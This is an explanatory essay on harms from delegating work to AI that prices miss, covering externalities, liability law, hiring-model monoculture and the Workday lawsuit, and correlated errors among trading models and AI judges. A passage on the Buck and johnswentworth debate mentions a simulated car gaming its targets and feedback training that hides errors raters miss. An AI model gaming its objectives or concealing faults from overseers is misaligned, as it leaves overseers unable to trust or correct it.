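# Harms from gradual AI delegation that market prices do not register

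## Which harms reach a price and which do not

Companies and public bodies are handing work to artificial intelligence one task at a time. When an AI system does a task badly, the people who pay for the result often notice and complain or take their business elsewhere, which gives the firm a reason to fix the fault. Some harms don't prompt this response, because they fall on people who never bought anything from the firm or appear years after the decision that caused them. Economists have studied such harms for more than a century, mostly using smoke, cattle and roads as examples, and most of their findings apply to AI.

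The setting is a *slow takeoff*, in which AI capability and use grow over years, so society can notice problems and react before AI becomes far more capable than people. A fast takeoff would leave too little time to learn from early failures. *Delegation* means handing an AI system a task or decision that people used to handle, with or without a person checking the result. A clerk who forwards a program's draft reply unread is delegating. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes the most extensive form of delegation, to AI agents that accept a general instruction, form a plan and carry it out over a long period with little direct oversight. OpenAI released an agent that operates a web browser in January 2025 and one for multi-step software engineering that May. On OpenAI's five-stage scale of AI development, systems at the third stage act on a user's behalf for several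 days, and systems at the fifth do the work of an entire organisation.

### How a price carries news of a harm

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the standard account of how prices carry information. Suppose a source of tin fails, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. The price of tin rises. People who use tin economise on it, producers of substitutes make more, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those substitutes, although hardly anyone involved knows which event raised the price. Hayek was impressed by how little each participant needs to know to do the right thing, and he compared a producer to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

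Harm can reach prices in the same way if it changes what somebody buys, sells or asks to be paid. For example, if a haulage firm hands route planning to an AI system that picks roads on which the lorries arrive late, customers switch to another carrier or insist on a discount. The managers can respond to the fall in revenue without understanding the fault. That fall is a *price signal*, meaning a change in revenue, cost, wages, premiums or asset values from which a decision-maker learns of a benefit or harm and has a reason to act.

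Now suppose the lorries arrive on time because they cut through villages at night. Residents lose sleep and their road wears out. They aren't the firm's customers, so its revenue holds steady. Hayek admired how little managers need to know when they can rely on prices, but this also means they get no warning of harms that don't affect prices.

AI may also distort prices themselves. Hadfield and Koh consider agents that shop on people's behalf and sometimes choose wrongly. In a large market, prices stay roughly where they should be if the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If many agents favour the same marketplace, or a third party manipulates their choices, prices can drift away from what people want. This result is theoretical, and Hadfield and Koh present it as a question for research.

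### Externalities, and losses that only resemble them

The villagers' lost sleep is an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone who neither makes the decision nor trades with those who do. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) explains that producers make too much of a polluting good because their private costs are lower than the costs to society as a whole.

The analysis goes back to Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In Pigou's typical case, one person provides a paid service to another and thereby harms third parties who have no practical way to obtain compensation. Factory smoke dirties a town's washing and forces its residents to buy more artificial light. Motor cars wear out the surface of public roads. A landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the neighbouring land, but if the neighbour is the landowner's tenant, the two can settle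 the damage by adjusting the rent. The tenancy gives the same damage a price. For cases where no such contract exists, Pigou proposed taxes and bounties. A *Pigouvian tax* equals the harm that a decision does to others, so that the decision-maker's costs include that harm.

Delegation also hurts people just by changing prices. When translation software lets agencies charge less, freelance translators earn less, although nobody has damaged anything they own. Economists call this a *pecuniary externality*, an effect that reaches other people only through the prices they face and the incomes they earn. Buyers gain what the old producers lose through lower prices. Pigou thought it a fallacy to count such losses as a social cost, and pointed out that counting them would have required railways to compensate the canals.

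He proved the point by considering each unit of output separately. Suppose an old machine makes an article for 6 in running costs and its owner sells it for 10, earning 4. The owner of a new machine can take over that sale only by charging less than 6, because the old machine's owner would match any price above 6 rather than stop producing. Buyers then save at least the 4 that the old machine's owner loses.

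So lost income among displaced workers does not by itself show that prices have missed something. But the gains offset the losses only in total, and they usually go to clients rather than to the translators who lost income. The offset is also weaker when people cannot insure themselves against the change. "Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter When Contingent Claims Markets Are Incomplete", a 1982 article by Lee Hsien Loong and Richard Zeckhauser, describes this exception. A contingent claim is a contract that pays out if a named event occurs, and translators could hardly have bought one against their own skill becoming obsolete.

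### When the parties can bargain

Economists who followed Pigou usually concluded that the law should tax a factory that harms its neighbours, make it pay damages, or move it out of town. Coase (1960) objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* that this answers the wrong question. He argued that harm is reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours harms the factory, so the question is which harm to allow.

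His best-known example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's crops. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so at $1 a ton the third steer costs the farmer $3. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he will keep the third steer only if its meat brings in at least $3 more than the other costs of raising it. If the law leaves the loss with the farmer, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of the animal, and the cattle-raiser gives up that money by keeping it. The third steer therefore costs the cattle-raiser $3 under either rule, so the herd ends up the same size and the law affects only which of the two is richer.

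All this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it. Helbling lists three requirements: well-defined property rights, low transaction costs, and no uncertainty or hidden information. None of these holds for the villagers on the haulier's routes. They would have to discover which firm's software was sending the lorries, agree on a joint offer among thousands of households, and monitor the routes afterwards. Coase's own example of this kind was factory smoke, for which he thought direct regulation might be the answer. His other point holds even where bargaining fails. Showing that a delegated task hurts outsiders does not settle whether the firm should stop, because stopping would also leave someone worse off.

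### Four conditions

These accounts imply that the person who decides bears the cost of a harm only under certain conditions. The victim must already exist and must either trade with that person or hold an enforceable claim. Someone must be able to see the harm and trace it to its source. There must also be money to pay for the loss, or a pool that shares it.

Harms reach a price most simply through trade. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that customers who fully understand a product's risks pay less for a risky one, which gives the maker the right incentive without help from the law. Strangers have no payment to withhold, so a legal claim has to provide that incentive for them. Let a firm spend *x* on care, let *p(x)* be the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and let *h* be the harm an accident does. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*.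 A firm that must pay *h* after every accident has that sum as its expected cost, so it chooses the same level of care. If the firm owes strangers nothing, its cost is only *x*, and it has no reason to spend anything on protecting them.

Claims fail when nobody can identify the injurer or prove that it caused the harm. Shavell's example is pollution of uncertain origin. If a firm is held liable for only a fraction *q* of the harms it causes, damages for a harm of size *h* would have to rise to *h*/*q* to restore its incentive to prevent them. Courts also hold a polluter liable only for the cancers its own pollution caused, and a victim may be unable to show which those are. When harm is spread thinly, each victim's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. In another of Shavell's examples, a firm could prevent an otherwise certain loss for a hundredth of its size, but the loss is smaller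 than the cost of suing, so no victim sues and the firm does not prevent it. Shavell cites estimates that administrative costs are a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

Even a proven claim is worth no more than the injurer can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses people and firms whose liabilities exceed their assets plus insurance. They take too little care and do too much of the risky activity because they ignore the part of the loss they could never pay. Insurance helps by pooling rare, large losses, and an insurer that can observe a firm's care will charge a premium equal to the expected loss at that level of care, *p(x)h*, which restores the firm's incentive to be careful.

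Pigou's closest case of harm to later claimants is a tenant farmer who, at the end of a lease, takes so much out of the land that the yield is lower for years afterwards. The next tenant has no say in this, but the landlord will let the farm again and so has a reason to write penalties for bad husbandry into the lease. An owner's interest in the future value of an asset thus protects its later users, at least in part. Nobody owns a body of shared knowledge or a profession's stock of skill, so no owner has a financial reason to preserve them for the people who will need them later.

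### The arithmetic of one decision

For example, delegating route planning might save the haulage firm 100 but cause expected harm of 130. The firm bears 20 of that harm in late deliveries and damaged lorries, and the villages bear the other 110. The firm therefore gains 100 − 20 = 80, while society as a whole loses 130 − 100 = 30. Even careful, well-informed managers could go ahead, because the decision is profitable for the firm.

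Giving the villagers a legal claim changes the outcome only if the firm expects to pay them more than 80. The table shows how easily the expected payment falls short of that when one of the other conditions fails.

| Position of the villagers | Firm expects to pay them | Firm's gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | 0 | 80 |
| Valid claim, but they can trace one harm in four | 27.5 | 52.5 |
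| Valid claim, but the harm is a 1-in-100 chance of a crash costing 11,000, and the firm owns 1,000 | 10 | 70 |
| Valid claim, always traced, paid in full | 110 | −30 |

Society's loss is 30 in every row, because compensation only moves money between the parties. Quadrupling damages to 440, in line with Shavell's formula, would correct the second row but not the third, where the firm has already run out of money.

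A firm rarely has to abandon delegation to avoid the harm. Suppose a setting that costs 15 would keep the firm's lorries off village roads at night and remove the whole harm of 110. Society would then gain 100 − 15 − 20 = 65. The firm's gain would fall from 80 to 65, so it leaves the setting off unless someone has a claim against it. Unpriced harms often persist because nobody has a reason to pay for a cheap precaution like this one.

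### Will the problems of a slow takeoff attract their own repair?

One hopeful argument is that most AI failures will meet the conditions well enough. Buck (2022) made this case in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, published on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Buck reasoned that in a slow takeoff, many problems of control will first appear in ordinary systems that threaten nobody's survival, and that companies will assign many of their own engineers to these problems because they want the systems to work. People worried about catastrophe should therefore, in Buck's view, ask which parts of the problem industry will leave undone. Buck expected developers to adopt at least the simple versions of several safety techniques without prompting, such as using existing AI systems to help evaluate new ones, because these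 are obvious things to try. The same reasoning extends to governments, which can respond more easily to failures they have seen than to predicted ones.

The examples that support this view are faults that annoy the user. In the comments on the post, Buck cited Facebook's news feed, which chose items to maximise clicks. Many people disliked the result, and researchers came to distrust the feed largely from using it themselves. johnswentworth agreed that this could not last because customers were unhappy, and as he recalled, Facebook soon moved to a measure less centred on clicks. Another commenter described a programmer who catches a self-driving car gaming its targets in simulation, adjusts the targets, and repeats this until 1,001 patches make the car behave reasonably most of the time. He meant this as a criticism, since patches for one car teach little about other systems. But the example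 also illustrates how much repair commercial pressure can bring about when the people paying can easily see the fault.

The same news feed example led johnswentworth to the opposite conclusion. Once the clickbait is gone, users may see only opinions they already hold. The feed looks fine to them, so this state is commercially more stable. Other people can still see that the feed is bad for these users, and their criticism puts some pressure on the company. Some effects, however, go unnoticed, or nobody connects them with the feed. The company has a reason to fix problems until customers stop seeing any, but no reason to go further. Worse, fixing visible faults may create hidden ones. He made the same complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers human raters approve of. This training does not penalize errors the raters miss, so it can hide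 faults as well as remove them.

Buck answered that once the public uses such systems widely, people will notice that they are slightly off, and that small disasters will make the larger danger more obvious. Neither side offered much evidence. As johnswentworth himself says, there is no widely recognised example of a harm nobody notices, and there probably won't be one soon, which makes this part of his case hard to test. The claim about incentives is stronger, because it needs only the ordinary assumption that firms spend money where customers respond. Buck and johnswentworth also disagree less than it seems, since Buck never claimed that industry would fix everything and feared that the researchers in charge of later systems would not be cautious enough.

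Visibility is only one of the four conditions. Businesses can overlook a harm that everyone knows about if the people who suffer it are not customers or are not yet born. For example, villagers can hear lorries passing at night, but the noise does not affect the haulier's revenue.

The commenter Steven Byrnes observed that a long takeoff does not help if the safety research takes a year longer than the takeoff does. Some of that research takes time however many people work on it, because critics have to refine arguments, and practitioners who reject a new idea may hold out for decades.

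### Corrections that bypass the market

Even if no customer registers a harm, courts, regulators, professions or voters may still resist it. Courts can award damages, which adds the harm to the firm's costs after the event, or order the activity to stop. But under the negligence rule, which Shavell describes as the dominant form of liability, a firm pays only if it took less than due care, and courts seldom ask how often it engaged in the activity. A haulier that runs every lorry with due care owes nothing for the harm its lorries still cause, however many it sends. Because AI makes each further decision cheap, the number of decisions can grow a great deal while each one meets the standard of due care.

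Regulation can work even when no one is willing to sue and the injurer cannot pay. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and regulation on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers could pay, whether they would face suit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell finds the existing division between the two broadly sensible, with heavy regulation where health and the environment are at stake. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), neither reduces risk to the right level, because regulators know too little about the risk and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. With a new technology, regulators' lack of knowledge is likely to be the harder problem to fix.

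Lawmakers have sometimes found ways around the problem of tracing harm to its source. Pigou describes a provision of Britain's National Insurance Act for districts with exceptionally high sickness rates. If the excess was due to neglect by employers, local authorities or water companies, they could be charged for the extra expense without proof of whose illness they had caused. A comparable rule for AI would use the rate of bad outcomes among everyone a system had handled, so somebody would have to collect those figures.

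Professional standards work before there is a victim to compensate. An engineer who can lose her licence has a reason to refuse to sign off an unsafe design even if the client is content with it. That protection lasts only as long as a licensed person makes the decision or checks it closely enough to refuse. Elections protect more people, because the villagers can vote whether or not they buy haulage, and a council can close the road to lorries at night. But people not yet born cannot vote, and the votes of the living would come to count for less under the hypothesis of *gradual disempowerment*, which holds that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

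## Job applicants screened by similar hiring models

An employer that buys a screening tool pays the vendor for a shortlist. The applicants who miss the shortlist are not the vendor's customers, and they usually never learn how the tool scored them. The employer could change vendor, but it sees only some of the tool's mistakes. It can spot a bad hire but can't observe how well the applicants it turned away would have done the job.

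Even if employers could count their wrong rejections, these mistakes would barely affect their costs. Suppose 50 good applicants compete for one post, and their value to the employer is spread evenly between 0 and 100. The best of the 50 is worth 98.0 on average. If the screening tool rejects ten of them at random, the best of the remaining 40 is worth 97.6 on average. The employer loses less than half a point because another good applicant fills the post. In one case in five, the ten include the person who would have been hired, and that person loses the full value of the job.

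Competition among vendors therefore does more to improve the shortlist than to protect the good people left off it.

### Rejected by all ten employers

A wrong rejection matters less if the next employer judges the applicant independently. Applicants lose some of this protection under *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models similar enough to make mistakes on the same cases.

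Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, and each wrongly rejects such applicants with probability 0.2. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject this applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. The chance rises to one in five if all ten use the same model and it gives them the same answer about the applicant.

| Outcome for a good applicant | Ten independent models | One shared model |
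|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong rejections | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of no wrong rejection | 11% | 80% |
| Chance of ten wrong rejections | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 |

Most good applicants do better under the shared model, since 80% of them never meet a wrong rejection. The whole harm falls on the other 20%. No employer could detect the change in its own records, because each still rejects one good applicant in five. (Errors that coincide also raise the variance of a total over many decisions, which matters more to traders than to applicants.)

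Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, trace some shared errors to shared training data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background, and ten vendors all train on the same 1,000 records. The chance that none of the records comes from such a person is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. All ten models may then reject everyone with that background, because the data contain no evidence that these people are qualified. If each vendor had collected its own 1,000 records, the chance of all ten missing the group would be about 1 in 22,000. Only more data can correct errors caused by a missing group. Other shared errors come from random choices during training, and Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, retraining on the same records with fresh random choices makes it less likely that every model fails the same person.

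### When employers also hire worse people

Sharing a model can hurt the employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can each have good reason to adopt a tool more accurate than their own judgement, but both may then hire worse people on average, even if the tool works as intended.

In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or buy a ranking from a vendor that offers the same one to both.

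The result depends on two assumptions. The first concerns a hiring committee that has hired its top-ranked candidate and has a second post to fill. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the committee will, on average, make a better hire by ranking the remaining candidates again, independently, than by taking the runner-up from the old list. The second assumption is that a firm choosing second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, since better candidates are then likely to remain.

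The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator, because an independent opinion has value. As the algorithm improves, it reaches an accuracy at which the firm does equally well with either. But the firm now does worse than it would if both firms used evaluators, because a rival with the improved algorithm takes better candidates. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each firm does strictly better by using it whatever the other does, but both remain worse off than if neither did.

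The Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper, divides the probability of a ranking by a fixed factor for every pair of candidates in the wrong order. In a small example that shows the size of the effects, three candidates are worth 10, 1 and 0, and the factor is 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. An evaluator then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is as follows.

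| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 4.78 | 4.68 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 4.99 | 4.74 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other chooses, so both firms buy it and each gets 4.74, when they could have had 4.78. The strongest candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% with separate evaluators. If the algorithm ranks that candidate last, both firms miss out, whereas a second evaluator may notice someone the first overlooked.

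The harm persists even though these firms pay for the tool. Each firm that buys it takes better candidates away from its rival, and neither can undo the loss by giving up the tool alone. However, the loss is usually small in the cases that Kleinberg and Raghavan compute. It is about 4% in one example with three candidates, and in an example with three firms the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under another standard ranking model, Plackett-Luce, sharing a tool makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there. Firms can also adapt their hiring strategies. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve drastically if firms consider whom their competitors will pursue instead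 of all interviewing the same top scorers.

In the 2021 paper, "social welfare" is the sum of what employers gain from their hires. That sum can fall only slightly even when the applicants whom the tool misjudges lose a lot.

### How often models err together

The arithmetic on shut-out applicants compares models that are completely independent with models that agree completely, and real models lie somewhere between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how alike models are on three datasets. Two come from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third, 20 models from five companies rated each of 60 résumés against each of 30 job descriptions, for a total of 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs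 by hand for comparison.

Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers looked at questions that both got wrong and counted how often the models picked the same wrong answer.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when both models err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if the same company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |

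On Helm, models' accuracy mattered more to how often they agreed than whether they shared a developer. If two models from different companies are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts that they will agree about 74% of the time, compared with 60% for two average models. An employer that avoids its competitors' vendor may therefore still get much the same errors, and the problem may grow as models improve. The newest models in the hiring experiment date from 2024, so applying the pattern to today's much stronger models is extrapolation.

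These percentages can't be used directly to calculate how often applicants are shut out, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, while the only wrong decision about a good applicant is rejection. The résumé data come closer to showing whether models misjudge the same people, which is what matters for hiring. Kim and colleagues measured how far each model's ratings departed from the human ratings, and found that these departures had a correlation of about 0.65 between models of average accuracy from different companies. Sharing a developer made no statistically clear difference. The 0.65 may be too high, because a mistake in the human rating shows up as a departure in both models.

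In a hiring simulation, every employer had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the employers used language models drawn at random from a set, about 20% got none. If they all used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because every employer would interview the same quarter. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuited to the job, and these percentages don't separate them from the suitable ones.

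The results changed in a second simulation, which fixed the number of jobs. Thirty employers with one vacancy each chose among 60 applicants, so half of the applicants went without a job however the employers ranked them. A version with hand-rated applicants supported the prediction that sharing a model hurts employers. Among the arrangements that used language models, employers hired the fewest of the best applicants when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the newest model from each company. Those models made more similar errors than models picked at random, but for this group of models, accuracy mattered more than diversity.

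Applicants who found work were better off on average under the shared model, because those it ranked highly received many offers and could choose among them. This average excludes applicants who got no job. Sharing a model also reduced the benefit of sending many applications. Under a shared model, sending thirty applications instead of one made a match about twice as likely, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

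### The case for monoculture

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 proof, has since defended monoculture against most of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) first respond to the charge that it excludes people. They argue that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates go without a job whether or not the firms share a model. A candidate rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by the others, because once that firm hires its top candidate, the runner-up ranks first at the next.

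When the number of vacancies is fixed, someone else gets a job whenever similar hiring models shut out a good applicant, so the models' similarity isn't a reason to expect higher unemployment. The calculation of how many applicants are shut out misses this because it assumes that an employer's decision on one applicant doesn't depend on the others. But an error the models share still determines which applicants go without jobs.

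Critics also fear that a shared model will shut out a whole social group, since one biased model is more likely than 90 models with the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate models can exclude people without ranking them last. Someone whom all 90 models rank second gets no job if every firm has a different favourite. Under either system, someone who knew nothing about the models would have to consider any ten applicants as likely as any other ten to be the ones left without a job. If every available model put some group or other at the bottom, a shared model would be certain to exclude an entire group, while separate models might not. If no model did so, only separate models could exclude a whole group, and they would do so by accident. Whether a shared model makes such exclusion more likely therefore depends on what biases real models have. If vendors share a bias, as correlated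 errors suggest they might, using different vendors offers little protection.

A further objection is that separate models at least give more people a chance. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires chances in proportion to the strength of people's claims. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this, but argue that even if it is true, it doesn't show that separate models are fairer. If two people deserve chances of 0.9 and 0.1, giving the job to the first for certain comes closer to that ideal than tossing a coin. This argument works if the model has identified the stronger candidate, but a coin toss would be much fairer to a good applicant whom the model misjudges.

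Monoculture might also leave the same people jobless every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent model responds to new credentials and recent job performance, and that separate models can also exclude the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its first choice. B gets no job, and if both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B gets no job again. The example shows that this can happen, but not that it happens often. And an applicant whom nobody hires has no recent job performance for a model to respond to. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, whose story comes from Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Behm was rejected repeatedly and eventually learned that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly marked him down for a mental health condition. Hedden and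 Raghavan's answer to the exclusion objection is weakest in cases like his, because another qualification would not have removed the condition.

One paper finds that concern for applicants' agency favours neither a shared hiring model nor separate ones. If a platform sends every firm the same score, an applicant can't learn from a first rejection and do better next time. But separate models give an advantage to people who can afford to apply widely. A single model gives applicants one target to game, though one that averages many assessments gives them more reason to actually improve.

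Hedden and Raghavan are more troubled by the objections about information. One is that separate evaluators together know more than any one of them, so they can collectively pick better people. Another, which they consider perhaps the strongest, is that a shared model may stop learning. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate's profile, a platform may take this as a sign of low quality and stop showing it to anyone. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, people who always choose what looks best so far are more likely to misidentify the better of two options if they share all their information than if they learn in separate groups. Firms can't all hire the same person, so they have to try lower-ranked candidates, but separate models still beat an ordinary shared one in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring.

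Their remedy is an ensemble, a single model that combines the estimates separate models would have made. It led to better hires than the separate models did in every simulation they report. But they doubt it is practical, because someone would have to gather and pay for each separate assessment. An ordinary vendor has little reason to do that if the employers are content with their shortlists.

Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, since a firm can profit by finding good people whom the shared model misses. This works if finding them costs less than they are worth to the firm, but the 2021 proof describes firms that would not profit from leaving the shared model. Hedden and Raghavan also cite a result that letting firms choose their own tools can reduce total welfare by at most half, and usually reduces it by far less. Even so, a firm deciding whether to search for overlooked candidates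 counts only its own gain from a better hire, not what the job would be worth to the person it finds.

### Can a rejected applicant make the vendor pay?

Hedden and Raghavan note that a shared model does make discrimination easier to detect, because the outcomes depend on a single ranking. It also gives the victims a single company to sue. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software, and received no offers. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he suspected that a machine was involved after he received a rejection in the middle of a weekend night. He sued Workday in February 2023.

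Mobley had never paid Workday anything, so he needed a legal claim, and Workday was not the employer that had turned him down. In July 2024 the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. It let him pursue the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent and that its tools had a *disparate impact*, meaning that they disproportionately harmed a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law from applicants in other states. The plaintiffs had alleged that the screening decisions originated in Workday's Californian operations, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate.

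The case now depends on whether the applicants can sue as a group. Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026) reports that when they asked for class status in September 2026, they argued that the expense and complexity of the case made individual lawsuits unrealistic. Shavell described the same obstacle. Lin had provisionally allowed a collective age claim in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the standard for approval at that stage is low. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to dissolve that group and to refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability that could cover millions of people. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Lin had not yet ruled on the age group and planned a hearing on the wider class in March.

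The two sides disagree about how much monoculture there is. The plaintiffs say that Workday's tools apply common screening logic across employers, so a court can decide once whether that logic discriminates. Workday denies discriminating. According to Infobae, it says that every customer configures the software differently and makes its own decisions, most customers have never used one of the three disputed features, and nobody has shown that the tools assessed most of the applications. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but that figure includes customers using it for payroll and purchasing, so it doesn't measure how many share a screening model. If Workday is right, its customers' errors are probably less alike and fewer applicants are rejected everywhere, but those who are would find it harder to sue together.

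A win for the plaintiffs would make wrong rejections cost the vendor money, which it could pass on in the price of the software, and would give liability insurers a reason to charge for the risk. If Lin dissolves the age group on the terms Workday proposes, its members could still sue individually, but few are likely to find that worthwhile. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective* suggest that lawsuits over such tools are rare partly because applicants don't know that employers use them.

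Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would cover only some of the errors, because they are suing under discrimination law, which protects people from rejection on grounds such as race, age or disability. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Lin accepted, at this early stage, that penalising gaps in employment could amount to disability discrimination. A qualified person whom the same model rejects everywhere because of an unusual career or an oddly formatted résumé would have no such claim, unless the error also disproportionately affected a protected group.

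## Trading agents that make the same mistake at once

Unlike two employers who reject the same good applicant, two investment funds can make each other's mistakes worse, because each fund's orders move the price at which the other trades. If one fund's model overrates a share and the other's underrates it, the first fund buys what the second sells and the price hardly moves. If both models wrongly flag a sound company as being in trouble, both funds sell, and the price falls further than either could have pushed it alone.

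The funds bear some of the cost, since they have sold a share for less than it is worth, and other people bear the rest. A pension scheme that has to sell that week gets too little, and the company raises less money if it issues new shares. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, describes how such losses spread. When asset prices fall, the collateral behind loans loses value and banks' capital shrinks, so banks lend less and indebted investors rush to sell. Losses that travel through prices are normally pecuniary externalities, which somebody else's gain offsets. The exception for missing insurance applies here, since a small business that loses its credit line could hardly have insured itself against other people's trading models.

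### What a firm's own tests miss

A fund can measure how large its model's errors are by running the model on past data, but it can't measure how often competitors' models err in the same direction, because competitors keep their models secret.

Suppose *N* firms each estimate what a share is worth. Every estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two firms have correlation ρ. To find the variance of the average error, add the *N* variances to the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divide by *N*²:

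[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first term comes from errors peculiar to each firm. As the number of firms grows, estimates that are too high increasingly cancel those that are too low, so this term shrinks towards zero. The second term comes from the error that all the firms share, so adding firms does not reduce it. If σ is $10, the average of 100 independent estimates has a standard deviation of $1. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is $4.56, and an unlimited number of firms would reduce it only to $4.47.

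Each firm contributes its own variance to the sum, plus its covariances with all the other firms. With ten firms and a correlation of 0.5, that makes σ² + 9 × 0.5σ² = 5.5σ². The firm's own tests reveal only σ², not the 4.5σ² that comes from its covariances with the other firms.

Those tests can even show an improvement when the firms' average error becomes more variable. Suppose all ten firms switch to a newer model that lowers the variance of each firm's error from 1 to 0.8 but raises the correlation between firms' errors from 0.1 to 0.5. Each firm sees a 20% improvement, but the variance of the average error more than doubles, from 0.19 to 0.44.

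Another way to express the loss is the effective number of models, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), the number of independent models that would give an equally steady average. It stays below 1/ρ however large *N* becomes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) calculates how much shared errors reduce the evidence from a panel of AI judges, which are language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers use such votes to grade and train other models. The panel had ten judges, made from five small, openly available models with two styles of prompt each. On 1,133 pairs of answers with a trusted label, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would give less evidence than five independent ones.

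Anyone who treats the judges' votes as independent will be too confident in the result. For one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. They found a significant difference in 79% of panels when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when it counted each pair once.

Stronger judges made more similar errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right 93% of the time, more often than that of any other group on the first dataset, including a mixed group of eleven equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. On a second dataset, where the three were less accurate,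 the mixed group did best. Independence helps, but a group can lose more accuracy from weaker members than it gains from their different errors.

### Seven models and 64 trading scenarios

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained. If a share costs $100 and is worth $120, for example, they removed the buying prompted by the $20 difference. The remainder is the model's reaction to everything else, and the researchers measured how strongly the remainders correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models.

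The correlation rose with the capability of the pair, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning or with a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Neither measure is related to finance. Averaging more models would not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021, so an unlimited number of such models would reduce variance about as much as two independent ones.

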